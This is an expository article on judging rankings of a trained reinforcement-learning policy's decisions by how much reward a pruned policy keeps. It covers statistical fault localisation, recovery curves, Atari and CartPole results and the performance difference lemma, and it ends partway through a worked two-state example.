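# Judging explanations of a trained policy by the reward it keeps when only its top-ranked decisions are retained

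## What it means to prune a policy and measure the reward it keeps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of choices by trying them out and collecting rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation the program can encounter. For most sizeable tasks, the policy is encoded in a neural network, which its makers can run but cannot easily interpret. One family of explanations ranks the policy's decisions from most to least important, so that a person can examine the few that matter. It is not obvious how to check such a ranking. A common test is to keep the policy's own actions only in the top-ranked situations, replace the rest with something simple, and measure how much reward remains.

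### Policies, episodes and reward

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes it as a loop. An agent, the learner and decision maker, observes the state of its environment and picks an action. One time step later, it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state.

One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go home to recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1, and a flat battery gives a reward of −3 because somebody has to rescue the robot. A search affects the battery with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. This is what "Markov" means, and it requires the state to contain everything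 about the past that affects the future.

A policy for this robot could be as short as "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low". A decision is a state together with the action the policy takes in it, so this policy consists of two decisions. A policy that plays a video game from the screen image has too many decisions to list.

Many tasks break into episodes, such as single games or single trips through a maze, each of which ends in a terminal state before the next begins afresh. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Often a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones: in an example from Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, with γ at 0.99. Chance enters through the environment and sometimes through the policy, so two episodes rarely give the same return.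 The value of a policy π is therefore an expectation, taken from the starting state s₀:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

Here R₁ is the reward that follows the policy's first action, R₂ the reward that follows its second, and so on to the end of the episode. Experimenters usually estimate the average undiscounted score over many episodes, which is simpler. J(π) denotes that average.

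### What a ranking is meant to explain

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts explanation methods by whether they explain one action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy. Rankings of decisions are meant to explain the whole policy. They resemble methods that summarise a policy by its "critical states", roughly the states with a large effect on the agent's behaviour, though Saulières notes that the definition varies between works.

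Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) conjecture in *Ranking Policy Decisions* that, of the n decisions a policy makes in a run of n time steps, only a small subset does any better than a simple default action would. A good ranking puts that subset at the top. On this account, a decision's importance is always relative to the default action.

Some explanations of a policy can be checked against its recorded actions. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) evaluates written rules that link conditions to actions. It treats the policy's recorded actions as the ground truth and uses measures such as accuracy to show how well the rules match them. A ranking can't be checked this way because it orders decisions by importance instead of predicting actions, and a log of states and actions doesn't record importance.

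Explanations of other kinds of model have the same gap. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) examine methods that score how much each input feature contributed to a single prediction. They applied four of these methods to one neural network's prediction that a person had diabetes. The methods disagreed, with one counting body mass index against the diagnosis and another counting it in favour. There is no known correct explanation to check them against. Researchers sometimes use the coefficients of a linear model as the right answer, but Rawal and colleagues object that this judges every individual explanation against the same fixed list.

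Computing the true ranking by brute force is also impractical, because it would require removing the decisions in every possible combination and measuring how much performance drops each time. With 50 states there are more than a thousand trillion combinations, and Pouget and colleagues call the exact ranking intractable for all but very simple policies. Decisions also interact, so the value of one depends on which others are in place, and it isn't clear that a single correct order always exists. Pouget and colleagues instead use what they call a proxy, the performance of policies built from the ranking. This measure is appealing because anyone can compute it for any ranking, and the field has few shared measures. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places directly within explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method.

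### The procedure

The test runs as follows.

1. Rank the states. Where there are too many to treat singly, group similar ones into abstract states and rank the groups. For CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, Pouget and colleagues round off the readings of position, speed and angle. For Atari video games they shrink each screen to 18 by 14 grey pixels.
2. Choose a default action, such as repeating the previous action or acting at random.
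3. Keep the policy's own action in the top fraction r of the ranked states. Use the default everywhere else, including in any state that the ranking never covered.
4. Run this pruned policy for many episodes, with no further training, and average the reward. Pouget and colleagues ran each pruned policy for 100 episodes in CartPole and in a grid world, and for 50 in each Atari game.
5. Raise r and run again, until no ranked state is left on the default.
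6. Plot the reward retained against the amount of the policy restored. The result is the recovery curve.

In symbols, let α(s) be the abstract state to which s belongs, rank[r] the set of top-ranked abstract states, and d the default action. The pruned policy is

$$\pi_r(s_0,\dots,s_t,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}) = \begin{cases} \pi(s_t) & \text{if } \alpha(s_t) \in \mathrm{rank}[r], \\ d(s_0,\dots,s_t,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

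The states on the upper line are called the restored states. The name fits the procedure described in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (Levin and Chockler, 2024), in which the experimenter starts with every state on the default and restores more of them in each successive pruned policy.

The default takes the whole history as its input because it may depend on more than the present state. "Repeat the previous action" means d = a_{t−1}, so the pruned policy has to store its last action even if the original policy uses no memory. For the random default, Pouget and colleagues draw an action for each state with equal probability from those available and reuse it whenever the state recurs. A default can also be one fixed action or a complete second policy. The choice affects which decisions look important. Pouget and colleagues point out that if the default in CartPole were "push right", states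 in which the pole leans left would matter more than those in which it leans right, because a push to the right would topple a left-leaning pole and steady a right-leaning one.

### Reward retained

The simplest measure of what survives is the plain ratio

$$\frac{J(\pi_r)}{J(\pi)}$$

which works well if the worst possible score is zero, as it is in CartPole and in the grid world. In many games it misleads, because an agent that presses buttons at random still scores points. The alternative subtracts the random policy's score from both:

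$$\frac{J(\pi_r) - J(\text{random})}{J(\pi) - J(\text{random})}$$

The plain and adjusted ratios can differ widely. In the Atari game Atlantis, with episodes capped at 600 steps, Pouget and colleagues report an average of 14,170 points for the trained policy and 7,950 for random play. A pruned policy that scored 11,060 would retain 78% of the reward by the plain ratio and 50% by the adjusted one. In Pong, random play averages −13.1 and the trained policy 6.7, so a pruned policy that scored halfway between them would have a negative plain ratio. Pouget and colleagues use the adjusted ratio for all their Atari results.

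Zero on the adjusted scale is the score of random play. A recovery curve starts at the score of a policy that always takes the default action, which can be above or below zero.

### Share of states and share of steps

The horizontal axis also has two versions. The share of states restored is the number of restored states divided by the number of ranked states, and the experimenter sets it by choosing r. The share of steps is the fraction of time steps in a run on which the pruned policy uses the original policy's action. It depends on which states the pruned policy visits, so it can't be set in advance. Pouget and colleagues measure it after the runs and plot the same data again against it.

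The share of states restored can differ widely from the share of steps in which the original policy acts. Suppose an agent spends 90 of every 100 steps in one waiting state. Restoring that state alone restores a tiny share of the states, but the original policy then acts in 90% of the steps. A ranking that simply lists the most visited states first will therefore seem to restore little of the policy when measured by states, and measuring by steps shows how much it actually restores.

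### An example with nine decisions

Suppose an agent on a grid can turn left, turn right or move forward. Its policy moves it forward four times, turns it right once, then moves it forward four more times to the goal. A state is the agent's position and the direction it faces, so the agent makes nine decisions on this route, each in a different state. The default is to repeat the previous action.

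Three of the nine decisions have to stay. The first move must stay because there is no previous action to repeat, so the default is undefined. The second, third and fourth moves can go, since repeating "forward" gives the same result. The turn must stay, or the agent would carry straight on. The first move after the turn must also stay, because the previous action is now "turn right" and repeating it would spin the agent on the spot. The default then supplies the remaining three moves. The pruned policy follows the original route exactly, with a third of the states restored and the original policy taking a third of the steps.

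According to the Farama Foundation, which publishes the MiniGrid family of grid worlds, an agent that reaches the goal earns 1 minus 0.9 times the share of the permitted steps it used, and an agent that fails earns 0. Pouget and colleagues report a limit of 322 steps for their grid world. With that limit, both policies here would earn about 0.975, so the reward retained is 100%.

If we restore only the first move and the turn, but not the move after it, the agent reaches the corner, turns right, and keeps turning. Every fourth step, it again faces the direction in which it arrived, where the restored decision is to turn right. It stays in the corner until the episode ends and earns no reward. The agent follows the original policy in two of the nine states, or 22%, and on about 25% of its steps.

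The curve for a ranking with the three necessary decisions at the top therefore stays at zero for one or two restored states and jumps to 100% at the third. If a ranking puts the move after the turn last, its curve stays at zero until all nine states are restored. Curves from real experiments are less regular and can fall as more states are restored, because a restored decision may lead the agent somewhere the default handles badly.

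The count of three also holds only for this default. If the agent instead acts at random wherever its own action is missing, it picks the right move in each of the six unrestored states with probability one third, so it follows the original route about once in 729 attempts. It would have to keep all nine decisions to be sure of following the route.

### Pruning without touching the network

Engineers more often use "pruning" to mean deleting a neural network's weights, its numerical parameters, to make the network smaller or faster to run. Pruning a policy in this test does neither. The experimenter keeps the whole network and adds a list of restored states and a default rule, which reduce the number of situations in which the network's output determines the action.

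*Representation of Reinforcement Learning Policies in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2020) uses the term in an intermediate sense. It defines a pruned policy that acts at random in states visited less often than some threshold, using a case formula much like the one above. The aim is to store a policy with fewer parameters, and a theorem bounds the expected reward lost. The bound tightens as the number of recorded runs grows. The paper offers the pruned policy as compression, not as evidence about an explanation, and does not claim that frequent states are the important ones.

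The test takes little compute because it requires only running episodes, with no further training. A ten-point curve for an Atari game, with 50 episodes per point and at most 600 steps per episode, takes at most 300,000 steps of play. The experimenter doesn't need access to the policy's parameters or training data, only a way to get its action in a given state.

Pruning without retraining ties the result to the policy under study, because every restored action is one that the original policy would have taken in that state. If training resumed after pruning, the agent could learn to compensate for a bad selection of states, and the final score would partly reflect the new learning. However, a pruned policy can drift into off-distribution states, which the original policy rarely or never reaches.

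### From surviving reward to a good explanation

When a pruned policy keeps most of the reward with few states restored, it is natural to conclude that the ranking found the decisions that matter. Pouget and colleagues report that their pruned policies perform about as well as the originals, and they take this as support for the accuracy of their ranking. They also say the ranking can be used to explain policies, but concede that any strong claim about interpretability would need a user study. Levin and Chockler also use the reward a pruned policy keeps as a proxy for the accuracy of their own rankings.

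The measurement directly shows only that a certain set of decisions, together with a certain default, is enough to earn the reward. The ranking may still be inaccurate. In the nine-decision example, any order that puts the three necessary decisions first produces the same curve, and 4,320 of the 362,880 possible orders do so. Even an accurate ranking would still have to help a person understand something about how the policy works. The claim to be examined is that retained reward can stand in for both accuracy and helpfulness, so that a ranking is a good explanation of the policy if its top decisions preserve the reward.

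## The first experiment: ranking decisions by statistical fault localisation

Pouget and colleagues ranked decisions with statistical fault localisation, a technique programmers use to find bugs. It needs no access to the policy's internals and only counts which states and outcomes occur together. They used the pruning test to check whether those counts had identified the decisions that earn the reward.

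### Finding faults by counting

Spectrum-based fault localisation, or fault localisation for short, uses statistics to narrow the search for a faulty line in a program that may have many thousands. A tool runs the program on a suite of tests and records which tests pass and which statements each test executes. A statement gets a high "suspiciousness" score if many failing tests and few passing ones execute it. The programmer then inspects the statements from the highest score down until they find the fault. There are many formulas for the score, and Pouget and colleagues note that none is best for every kind of program and that it is good practice to use several.

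The scores measure association only. If a harmless statement always runs together with a faulty one, their counts are identical and the two tie.

Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, had already applied the technique to neural networks. They ranked the features of an input image and used the ranking to build an explanation, defined as a minimal set of features sufficient to produce the network's decision. A minimal set that preserves the output is therefore an explanation by definition. The claim about policies is weaker, because the preserved reward is only a proxy for the quality of the ranking.

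### Mutant runs

For a policy, states replace program statements and episodes replace tests. A policy normally uses its own action in every state it visits, so we can't tell from its ordinary runs what any one decision contributes. Pouget and colleagues therefore generate mutant runs, in which the default action replaces the policy's action in randomly chosen states.

The first time the agent reaches a state in a run, the method assigns that state the default action with probability μ, the mutation rate, and otherwise keeps the policy's action. The choice holds for the rest of the run. With μ at 0.2, a run that visits 50 different states uses the default action in about ten of them. This method uses no computation on states the agent never reaches. Default actions can also lead the agent into off-distribution states, which then enter the ranking too.

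Each finished run counts as a pass or a fail. The experimenter chooses the pass condition, which might be that the agent reaches its destination or that it earns more than a certain reward. With a reward threshold, a run that barely passes counts the same as one that earns twice the threshold. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that if some states appear only after the agent has cleared the threshold, the method should not treat the decisions there as important, even if they earn much more reward.

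The mutation rate μ and the pass condition have to suit each other, because fault localisation works best with a balance of passing and failing runs. If μ is too high, nearly every run fails, and if it is too low, the runs contain too few replaced decisions to learn from. Pouget and colleagues tuned both settings by hand.

The mutation rate also matters for the pruning test. At μ = 0.2, the runs that measure one decision's importance leave about 80% of the agent's other decisions in place, whereas a pruned policy with 20% of its states restored has the opposite mix. A decision may hardly matter while its neighbours are intact but become essential once they are gone, or it may be useful only when they are present. The mutant runs measure importance under very different conditions from those at the left-hand end of a recovery curve, where a good ranking ought to stand out.

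The remaining setting is the state abstraction. Pouget and colleagues use none in MiniGrid. In Atari, they shrink the screens and reduce each pixel's brightness to a whole number from 0 to 8. In CartPole, they round the readings and drop the minus signs. This merges mirror-image states, which differ in the sign of every reading, and that is reasonable because balancing a pole is the same task on the left as on the right. But it also merges states that differ in only some of the signs. For example, a pole that leans right and is falling further right shares an abstract state with one that leans right and is swinging back up at the same speed. The two situations get the same score, though the decision may matter far more in one than in the other.

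### Four counts and four scores

For each abstract state, Pouget and colleagues keep four counts, using only the mutant runs that visited it.

| | Passing runs | Failing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's action used in this state | $a_{ep}$ | $a_{ef}$ |
| Default action used in this state | $a_{np}$ | $a_{nf}$ |

The letters e and n come from software, where they stand for "executed" and "not executed". Four standard formulas turn the counts into scores:

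$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{a_{ef}}{\sqrt{(a_{ef}+a_{nf})(a_{ef}+a_{ep})}}$$

$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{\dfrac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}}{\dfrac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}+\dfrac{a_{ep}}{a_{ep}+a_{np}}}$$

$$\text{Zoltar} = \frac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}+a_{ep}+\dfrac{10000\,a_{nf}\,a_{ep}}{a_{ef}}}$$

$$\text{Wong-II} = a_{ef}-a_{ep}$$

In software terms, Ochiai is the geometric mean of the share of failing tests that executed the statement and the share of tests executing it that failed. Tarantula compares how often failing tests executed the statement with how often passing tests did. Zoltar resembles Ochiai but adds a very heavy penalty when some failing tests did not execute the statement and some passing tests did. Wong-II is the number of failing tests that executed the statement minus the number of passing tests that did.

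The formulas give high scores to whatever accompanies failure, which is right for finding bugs. Applied literally to a policy, they give the highest scores to states in which following the policy accompanies failure. Since the method ranks states from the highest score down, a pruned policy would then restore the most harmful decisions first. The definitions in *Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) have the same orientation.

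Judging by the published results, the experiments almost certainly used the formulas in reverse. Pouget and colleagues print a heatmap of Tarantula scores for one MiniGrid route, in which the states where the agent has to turn score higher than those where it walks straight on. When the default is to repeat the previous action, missing a turn tends to cause failure. Following the policy at a turn is therefore associated with success, and the formula as written would give turns low scores. In CartPole, likewise, the scores are higher when the pole is close to falling. The simplest way to reverse the formulas is to exchange passes and fails, so that success becomes the event to be explained.

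Take an invented example. One hundred mutant runs visit a state in front of a door. The agent follows the policy there in 60 passing and 20 failing runs, and takes the default in 2 passing and 18 failing runs. With success as the event to be explained, the Ochiai score is

$$\frac{a_{ep}}{\sqrt{(a_{ep}+a_{np})(a_{ep}+a_{ef})}} = \frac{60}{\sqrt{62 \times 80}} \approx 0.85$$

For a state in a corridor, the corresponding counts are 50, 30, 12 and 8, which give a score of 50/√(62 × 80), or about 0.71. The door correctly ranks higher, whereas the unreversed formula gives 0.36 for the door and 0.54 for the corridor.

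These scores make the two states look more alike than they are. At the door, 75% of runs pass when the agent follows the policy and 10% pass when it takes the default. In the corridor, the figures are 62.5% and 60%, so the decision there makes almost no difference. It still scores 0.71 because the Ochiai score for a decision with no effect is the square root of the product of the pass rate and the share of runs that followed the policy, which is 0.70 here.

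This can put states in the wrong order. Suppose the agent seldom reaches a state beside the goal unless the run is already going well, and the counts there are 76, 4, 19 and 1. Runs pass 95% of the time whichever action the agent takes. With success as the event to be explained, the four formulas give:

| State | Ochiai | Tarantula | Zoltar | Wong-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.0089 | 40 |
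| Corridor | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.0007 | 20 |
| Beside the goal | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.0075 | 72 |

Ochiai and Wong-II both rank the decision beside the goal, which is irrelevant, above the decision at the door. Wong-II's score leaves out the runs that took the default and grows with the number of visits. Tarantula avoids this misranking because it gives 0.5 to any decision with no effect, whatever the pass rate.

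A more direct measure is the difference between the pass rate when the policy's decision in a state is kept and the pass rate when the default replaces it. None of the four formulas computes this difference. Once the agent has reached a state, chance alone determines whether the default is used there, so the difference is a fair estimate of how much replacing the decision changes the chance of passing at the given mutation rate. It is 65 percentage points at the door, 2.5 in the corridor and zero beside the goal.

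The ranking also depends on how one reverses the formulas. Exchanging "policy" and "default" instead of "pass" and "fail" would make Ochiai measure how strongly the default is associated with failure. The scores would then be 0.65, 0.29 and 0.10, which is the right order. The published definitions do not specify which exchange the experiments used.

Rare states are also hard to rank reliably. When success is the event to be explained, a state that appears in only one run gets the maximum Ochiai score of 1 if that run passed with the policy's action in place. If the default was in place instead, the numerator is zero. When many states appear only once or twice, much of their order is due to chance.

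### The tasks and settings

Pouget and colleagues tested the method on MiniGrid, CartPole and 23 Atari games, using policies trained with other people's code. In their MiniGrid task, a wall with one gap divides a 7 by 7 grid in two, and both the wall and the gap move between episodes. The agent sees only a cone in front of it, and the trained policy averages a reward of 0.88. In CartPole, the agent earns one point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200, which the trained policy reaches. The Atari policies came from the Atari Zoo, a public collection released by Uber.

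The experiment used 5,000 mutant runs each for MiniGrid and CartPole. In MiniGrid the mutation rate was 0.2, and a run passed if its reward was at least 0.8. In CartPole the rate was 0.4, and a run passed only if the agent kept the pole up for all 200 steps. The Atari games used a mutation rate of 0.2, but the appendix gives the size of their test suite as 1,000 runs in the table of settings and 500 in the discussion of computing time. Computing a ranking took about 10 minutes for CartPole, 29 for MiniGrid and between 22 and 36 for each Atari game.

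The Atari pass conditions are puzzling. Pouget and colleagues say they chose them to balance passes and fails, yet the threshold in their table is zero for 14 of the 23 games and below the average score of random play for 18. A threshold of zero is reasonable in Pong, where scores can be negative, but in Space Invaders, where random play averages 164.5 points, almost every mutant run should pass. The thresholds may be on a different scale from the scores. If they are on the same scale, many of the test suites must have contained hardly any failures, and the four counts would have carried little information about which decisions matter.

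There is no correct ranking to compare against, so Pouget and colleagues compare the fault-localisation ranking with two baselines. One puts the ranked states in random order, and the other sorts them by how often the mutant runs visited them. If the fault-localisation curve rises sooner than both baseline curves, the counts contain some information about which decisions earn the reward under that default.

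A poor curve is harder to interpret. The ranking may have missed a small set of decisions that would have been enough, or there may be no such set because the game requires a good choice at nearly every step. An exhaustive search could show which is true for a task as small as the nine-decision route described earlier, but every task in the experiment was larger.

### How much of the policy had to stay

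The table below collects the main results from Pouget and colleagues, which are the smallest percentages of states and of steps with which a pruned policy recovered 90% of the original reward. It includes every task in which the fault-localisation ranking reached that level. The first four columns of figures use "repeat the previous action" as the default. The last column uses a random action, and a dash there means that the paper reports no result. The fault-localisation figures use the best of the four scores at each point.

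| Task | States, fault localisation | States, random order | Steps, fault localisation | Steps, random order | Steps, fault localisation, random default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49 | 99 | 76 | 98 | 72 |
| CartPole | 31 | 65 | 22 | 69 | 61 |
| Assault | 45 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 98 |
| Atlantis | 50 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Battle Zone | 30 | 86 | 84 | 84 | 98 |
| Berzerk | 47 | 100 | 88 | 100 | never |
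| Breakout | 10 | 100 | 54 | 99 | 95 |
| Demon Attack | 20 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Hero | 48 | 96 | 86 | 96 | 96 |
| Ice Hockey | 65 | never | 91 | never | – |
| James Bond | 30 | 68 | 59 | 67 | – |
| Krull | 75 | 99 | 35 | 98 | – |
| Phoenix | 30 | 92 | 97 | 92 | 71 |
| Pong | 21 | 79 | 42 | 78 | 96 |
| Qbert | 40 | 100 | 84 | 100 | never |
| Riverraid | 95 | 100 | 99 | 100 | never |
| Seaquest | 48 | 94 | 92 | 91 | – |
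| Space Invaders | 30 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 95 |
| Star Gunner | 40 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 |

CartPole is the clearest success. The pruned policy kept 90% of the reward while following the original on 22% of steps and repeating the last push on the rest. The result was also good on Pong, where the pruned policy followed the original in 21% of states and on 42% of steps. On MiniGrid, it had to follow the original in about half of the states and on three quarters of the steps.

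The other Atari results are weaker. Six of the 23 games never reached 90%: Alien, Bank Heist, Boxing, Chopper Command, Road Runner and Yars' Revenge. This is partly because the agent kept meeting states that were absent from the mutant runs, and those states stay on the default even when every ranked state is restored. In 13 of the 17 games that did reach 90%, the pruned policy followed the original on at least 84% of steps. Across the 17, it followed the original in a median of 40% of states but on a median of 91% of steps.

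The two measures can be far apart. In Demon Attack, the pruned policy used the default in 80% of the ranked states but in only 2% of its steps, or about 12 steps in an episode of 600, so it followed the original policy almost the whole time.

Krull shows the opposite pattern, with 75% of states and 35% of steps. The two figures are separate minimums and can come from different pruned policies. The steps figure for Krull also has a reported spread of 21 percentage points either way.

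Pouget and colleagues write in their introduction that pruned policies maintain high performance, "similar or only slightly worse", while taking the default in most states, often 90% of them. If high performance means keeping 90% of the original reward, the table supports the figure of 90% of states only for Breakout. If it means keeping half the reward, the table also supports that figure for CartPole, Berzerk and Pong. The weaker claim, that the default can take over in most of the ranked states, holds for MiniGrid, CartPole and 13 of the 23 games. In Atlantis, the default can take over in exactly half of the ranked states.

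### Random order and visit frequency

The fault-localisation ranking beat a random order in every task that reached 90% when measured by states, usually by a wide margin. The results were much closer when measured by steps. In seven of the 17 Atari games, a random order came within one percentage point of the fault-localisation ranking or did better. In Phoenix, for instance, the random order needed the original policy on 92% of steps, compared with 97% for the fault-localisation ranking.

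Pouget and colleagues report five games in which the random order needed fewer steps than fault localisation to recover half of the reward. The largest gap was in Battle Zone, where the random order needed 42% of steps and fault localisation needed 76%. In those five games, the ranking did no better than chance at finding the few moments when the policy's own choice matters.

Fault localisation did much better in other games. At the 90% mark, it cut the share of steps from 98% to 35% in Krull, from 99% to 54% in Breakout and from 78% to 42% in Pong. The counts are informative in these games, despite the doubts about the pass conditions.

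Visit frequency is a more demanding baseline. It looks good by share of states, as expected, because it restores the most visited states first. By share of steps, Pouget and colleagues find it much worse than fault localisation in both CartPole and Krull, and they conclude that such simple rankings don't produce high-performing pruned policies. They report the visit-frequency results only in graphs.

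Levin and Chockler later reran the same baselines, with more mixed results. In Bowling and Krull, visit frequency recovered the reward with fewer states than fault localisation did. Measured by steps, visit frequency fell behind in Krull but remained competitive in Bowling. How often a state occurs can therefore be a fair guide to which decisions preserve reward in some games, although it does not measure what happens when the decision changes.

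### Changing the abstraction

The generic Atari abstraction groups screens by how they look when shrunk and converted to greyscale. For Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, Pouget and colleagues also made an abstraction by hand. It keeps only the positions of the ball and the paddle, each rounded to the nearest ten pixels.

With the hand-made version, the pruned policy needed 40% of the abstract states to keep 90% of the reward, up from 10%, but the share of steps fell from 54% to 41%. The policy and the default were the same in both cases, so changing the abstraction made the ranking look worse by states but better by steps. A percentage of states means little without a description of how the experimenter grouped them, and it can't be compared between tasks with different abstractions.

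The hand-made version also helped the random order, cutting its share of steps from 99% to 81%, so some of the improvement comes from the grouping itself. With fewer groups, the mutant runs visit each one more often and leave fewer situations unranked, which would help any ranking.

### Changing the default action

Pouget and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random action as the default, in MiniGrid, CartPole and 17 of the 23 Atari games. The share of steps needed for 90% of the reward rose from 42% to 96% in Pong, from 54% to 95% in Breakout, and from 22% to 61% in CartPole. In Berzerk, Qbert and Riverraid, the policy no longer reached 90% of the reward at all, and in Road Runner it no longer reached even 50%. The result improved in Phoenix, where the share fell from 97% to 71%, and barely changed in MiniGrid.

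They observe that the change generally made the results worse, but in many cases made little difference or helped. They attribute the worse results to repetition being a sensible default in most games. That is plausible, since a paddle already moving towards the ball should usually keep moving. It also means the good results for Pong and Breakout depended heavily on the default. With random actions, nine of the ten Atari games that still reached 90% needed the original policy on at least 95% of steps. In Pong, ranking states randomly then required the original policy on 89% of steps, compared with 96% for fault localisation.

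Some of the decline may come from the settings. Pouget and colleagues kept the mutation rates and pass conditions they had tuned for the original default, so the balance of passing and failing runs may have been worse.

The experiment also leaves open the more important question of whether a ranking made with one default would recover the reward under another, and how many top states the two rankings would share. The mutant runs use the default too, so changing it produces a new ranking as well as a new pruned policy. The results show only how well a ranking made with random actions performs when random actions also fill the gaps. If a ranking works only with the default that produced it, its top decisions are the ones where that default fails, and anyone who reads them as the policy's most important decisions will be misled.

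### A good policy and a poor one

Pouget and colleagues also compared two CartPole policies. One earned the full 200 points and the other, whose training they had stopped early, earned 97. The researchers ranked the states by the good policy's Tarantula scores and checked how often the two policies chose the same action. In the top 10% of states, the policies agreed on about 80% of actions, compared with about 64% over all the states considered. In the 10% of states that the agent visited most often, the policies disagreed greatly.

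Pouget and colleagues suggest that the agent learns early in training what to do in the most important states. The comparison offers some support for the ranking without relying on pruning, since agreement would not rise at the top of a random order. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from one pair of policies in one task, and with only two possible actions, two policies that chose at random would agree half the time.

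The two policies mostly make the same decisions in the states at the top of the ranking, although one earns twice the reward of the other. In CartPole, these are the states where the pole is close to falling, and the right push may be obvious enough there that even a half-trained policy finds it. Explaining why the better policy earns more would require looking further down the ranking, where the two policies differ more.

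## What a reward recovery curve measures and why it need not rise

Pouget and colleagues summarised each ranking by the smallest share of states, or of steps, that a pruned policy needed to reach 90% of the original reward. That figure is one point on a recovery curve. An exact formula for the reward lost at every point shows that a decision's effect on the curve depends on which other decisions are already in place. So a curve can stay flat while the experimenter restores useful decisions, and it can also fall.

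### The exact loss from pruning

In the formula, $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the original policy π. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action a once in s and follows π after that. The difference, $V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return the agent loses by taking a once in s instead of following π.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the gap between any two policies is a sum of such one-time costs. The result is now known as the performance difference lemma. For pruning, let K be the set of restored states and $\pi_K$ the pruned policy. Then

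$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_K) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_K}\left[\sum_{t\,:\,s_t \notin K} \gamma^t \left(V^\pi(s_t) - Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)\right)\right]$$

The left side is the expected return lost. The expectation on the right averages over runs of the pruned policy, not the original. The sum covers only the steps on which the agent is outside K, where $a_t$ is the default action. The factor $\gamma^t$ discounts later steps, and setting γ to 1 gives the undiscounted score that the pruning experiments use.

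Each term is computed as if the original policy resumed right after the default action. If the pruned policy takes the default again on the next step, that step adds its own term, so the total is still exact.

The proof is short. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a version that follows a single run. By definition, $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $R_{t+1} + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$, so at each step of a run of the pruned policy

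$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^t\left(Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - V^\pi(s_t)\right)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^t R_{t+1}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1} V^\pi(s_{t+1})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^t V^\pi(s_t)\right]$$

Summing these over the run cancels the value of every state except the starting state, because each of the other values appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is therefore the pruned policy's expected return minus the original's. In the restored states, the agent takes the original policy's action, for which Q equals V on average, so those steps contribute nothing.

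Kakade and Langford's statement of the lemma has a factor of 1/(1 − γ) instead of the sum over steps, because they average over a discounted distribution of states with weights scaled to sum to 1. Sun's *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (2021) derives both forms and leaves the version for fixed-length episodes as an exercise. That version suits the Atari experiments, where play stops after 600 steps. The value of a screen then depends on how many steps remain, so V and Q must take the step number as an input along with the state.

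The default "repeat the previous action" depends on the past, but the proof still works because it doesn't rely on how the pruned policy picks its actions. It requires only that the environment and the original policy depend on nothing but the current state. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) proves a more general form of the lemma in which even the environment may depend on the whole history.

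### Fixed costs and shifting visits

When the default depends only on the present state, the loss takes a simpler form:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_K) = \sum_{s \notin K} n_K(s)\, c(s), \qquad c(s) = V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s, d(s))$$

$n_K(s)$ is the expected number of visits to s in a run of the pruned policy, with later visits discounted. The cost c(s) depends on the original policy and on the default, and it stays the same however many states the experimenter restores. The visit count changes with K because the other restored states affect where the agent goes. A state with a small c(s) can therefore account for most of the loss if the pruned policy gets stuck in it, while even a very large c(s) adds nothing if the policy never reaches that state.

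Kakade and Langford describe a related "measure mismatch". The effect of a slight policy change on reward depends on the states the unchanged policy visits, whereas the effect of a large change depends on the states the changed policy visits. They studied improving policies, but the same is true of pruning them. Mutant runs replace only a minority of decisions, so the states they visit can differ from those a heavily pruned policy visits.

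The cost c(s) can't be negative if the original policy is optimal. Trained policies often aren't, and pruning raises the reward where the default is better than the policy's own action. A pruned policy can therefore retain more than 100% of the original reward. The adjusted ratio, which subtracts the random policy's score, reverses if the trained policy scores below random play, so that a higher pruned score gives a lower ratio. Pouget and colleagues list a trained Asteroids policy that averages 301 points, against 564 for random play. A pruned policy that scored 700 would then have an adjusted ratio of −52%. Their results tables omit Asteroids.

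### An example with two states

Suppose an agent starts in state A. The policy's action there earns nothing and leads to state B, while the default action earns 4 and ends the episode. At B, the policy's action earns 10 and the default action earns 0, and both end the episode. There is no discounting.

The original policy goes from A to B and earns 10, so both states have a value of 10. Taking the default once reduces the return by 10 − 4 = 6 at A and by 10 − 0 = 10 at B. The table checks the lemma for each possible set of restored states.

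| Restored states | What the agent does | Loss by the lemma | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Takes the default at A and exits | 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
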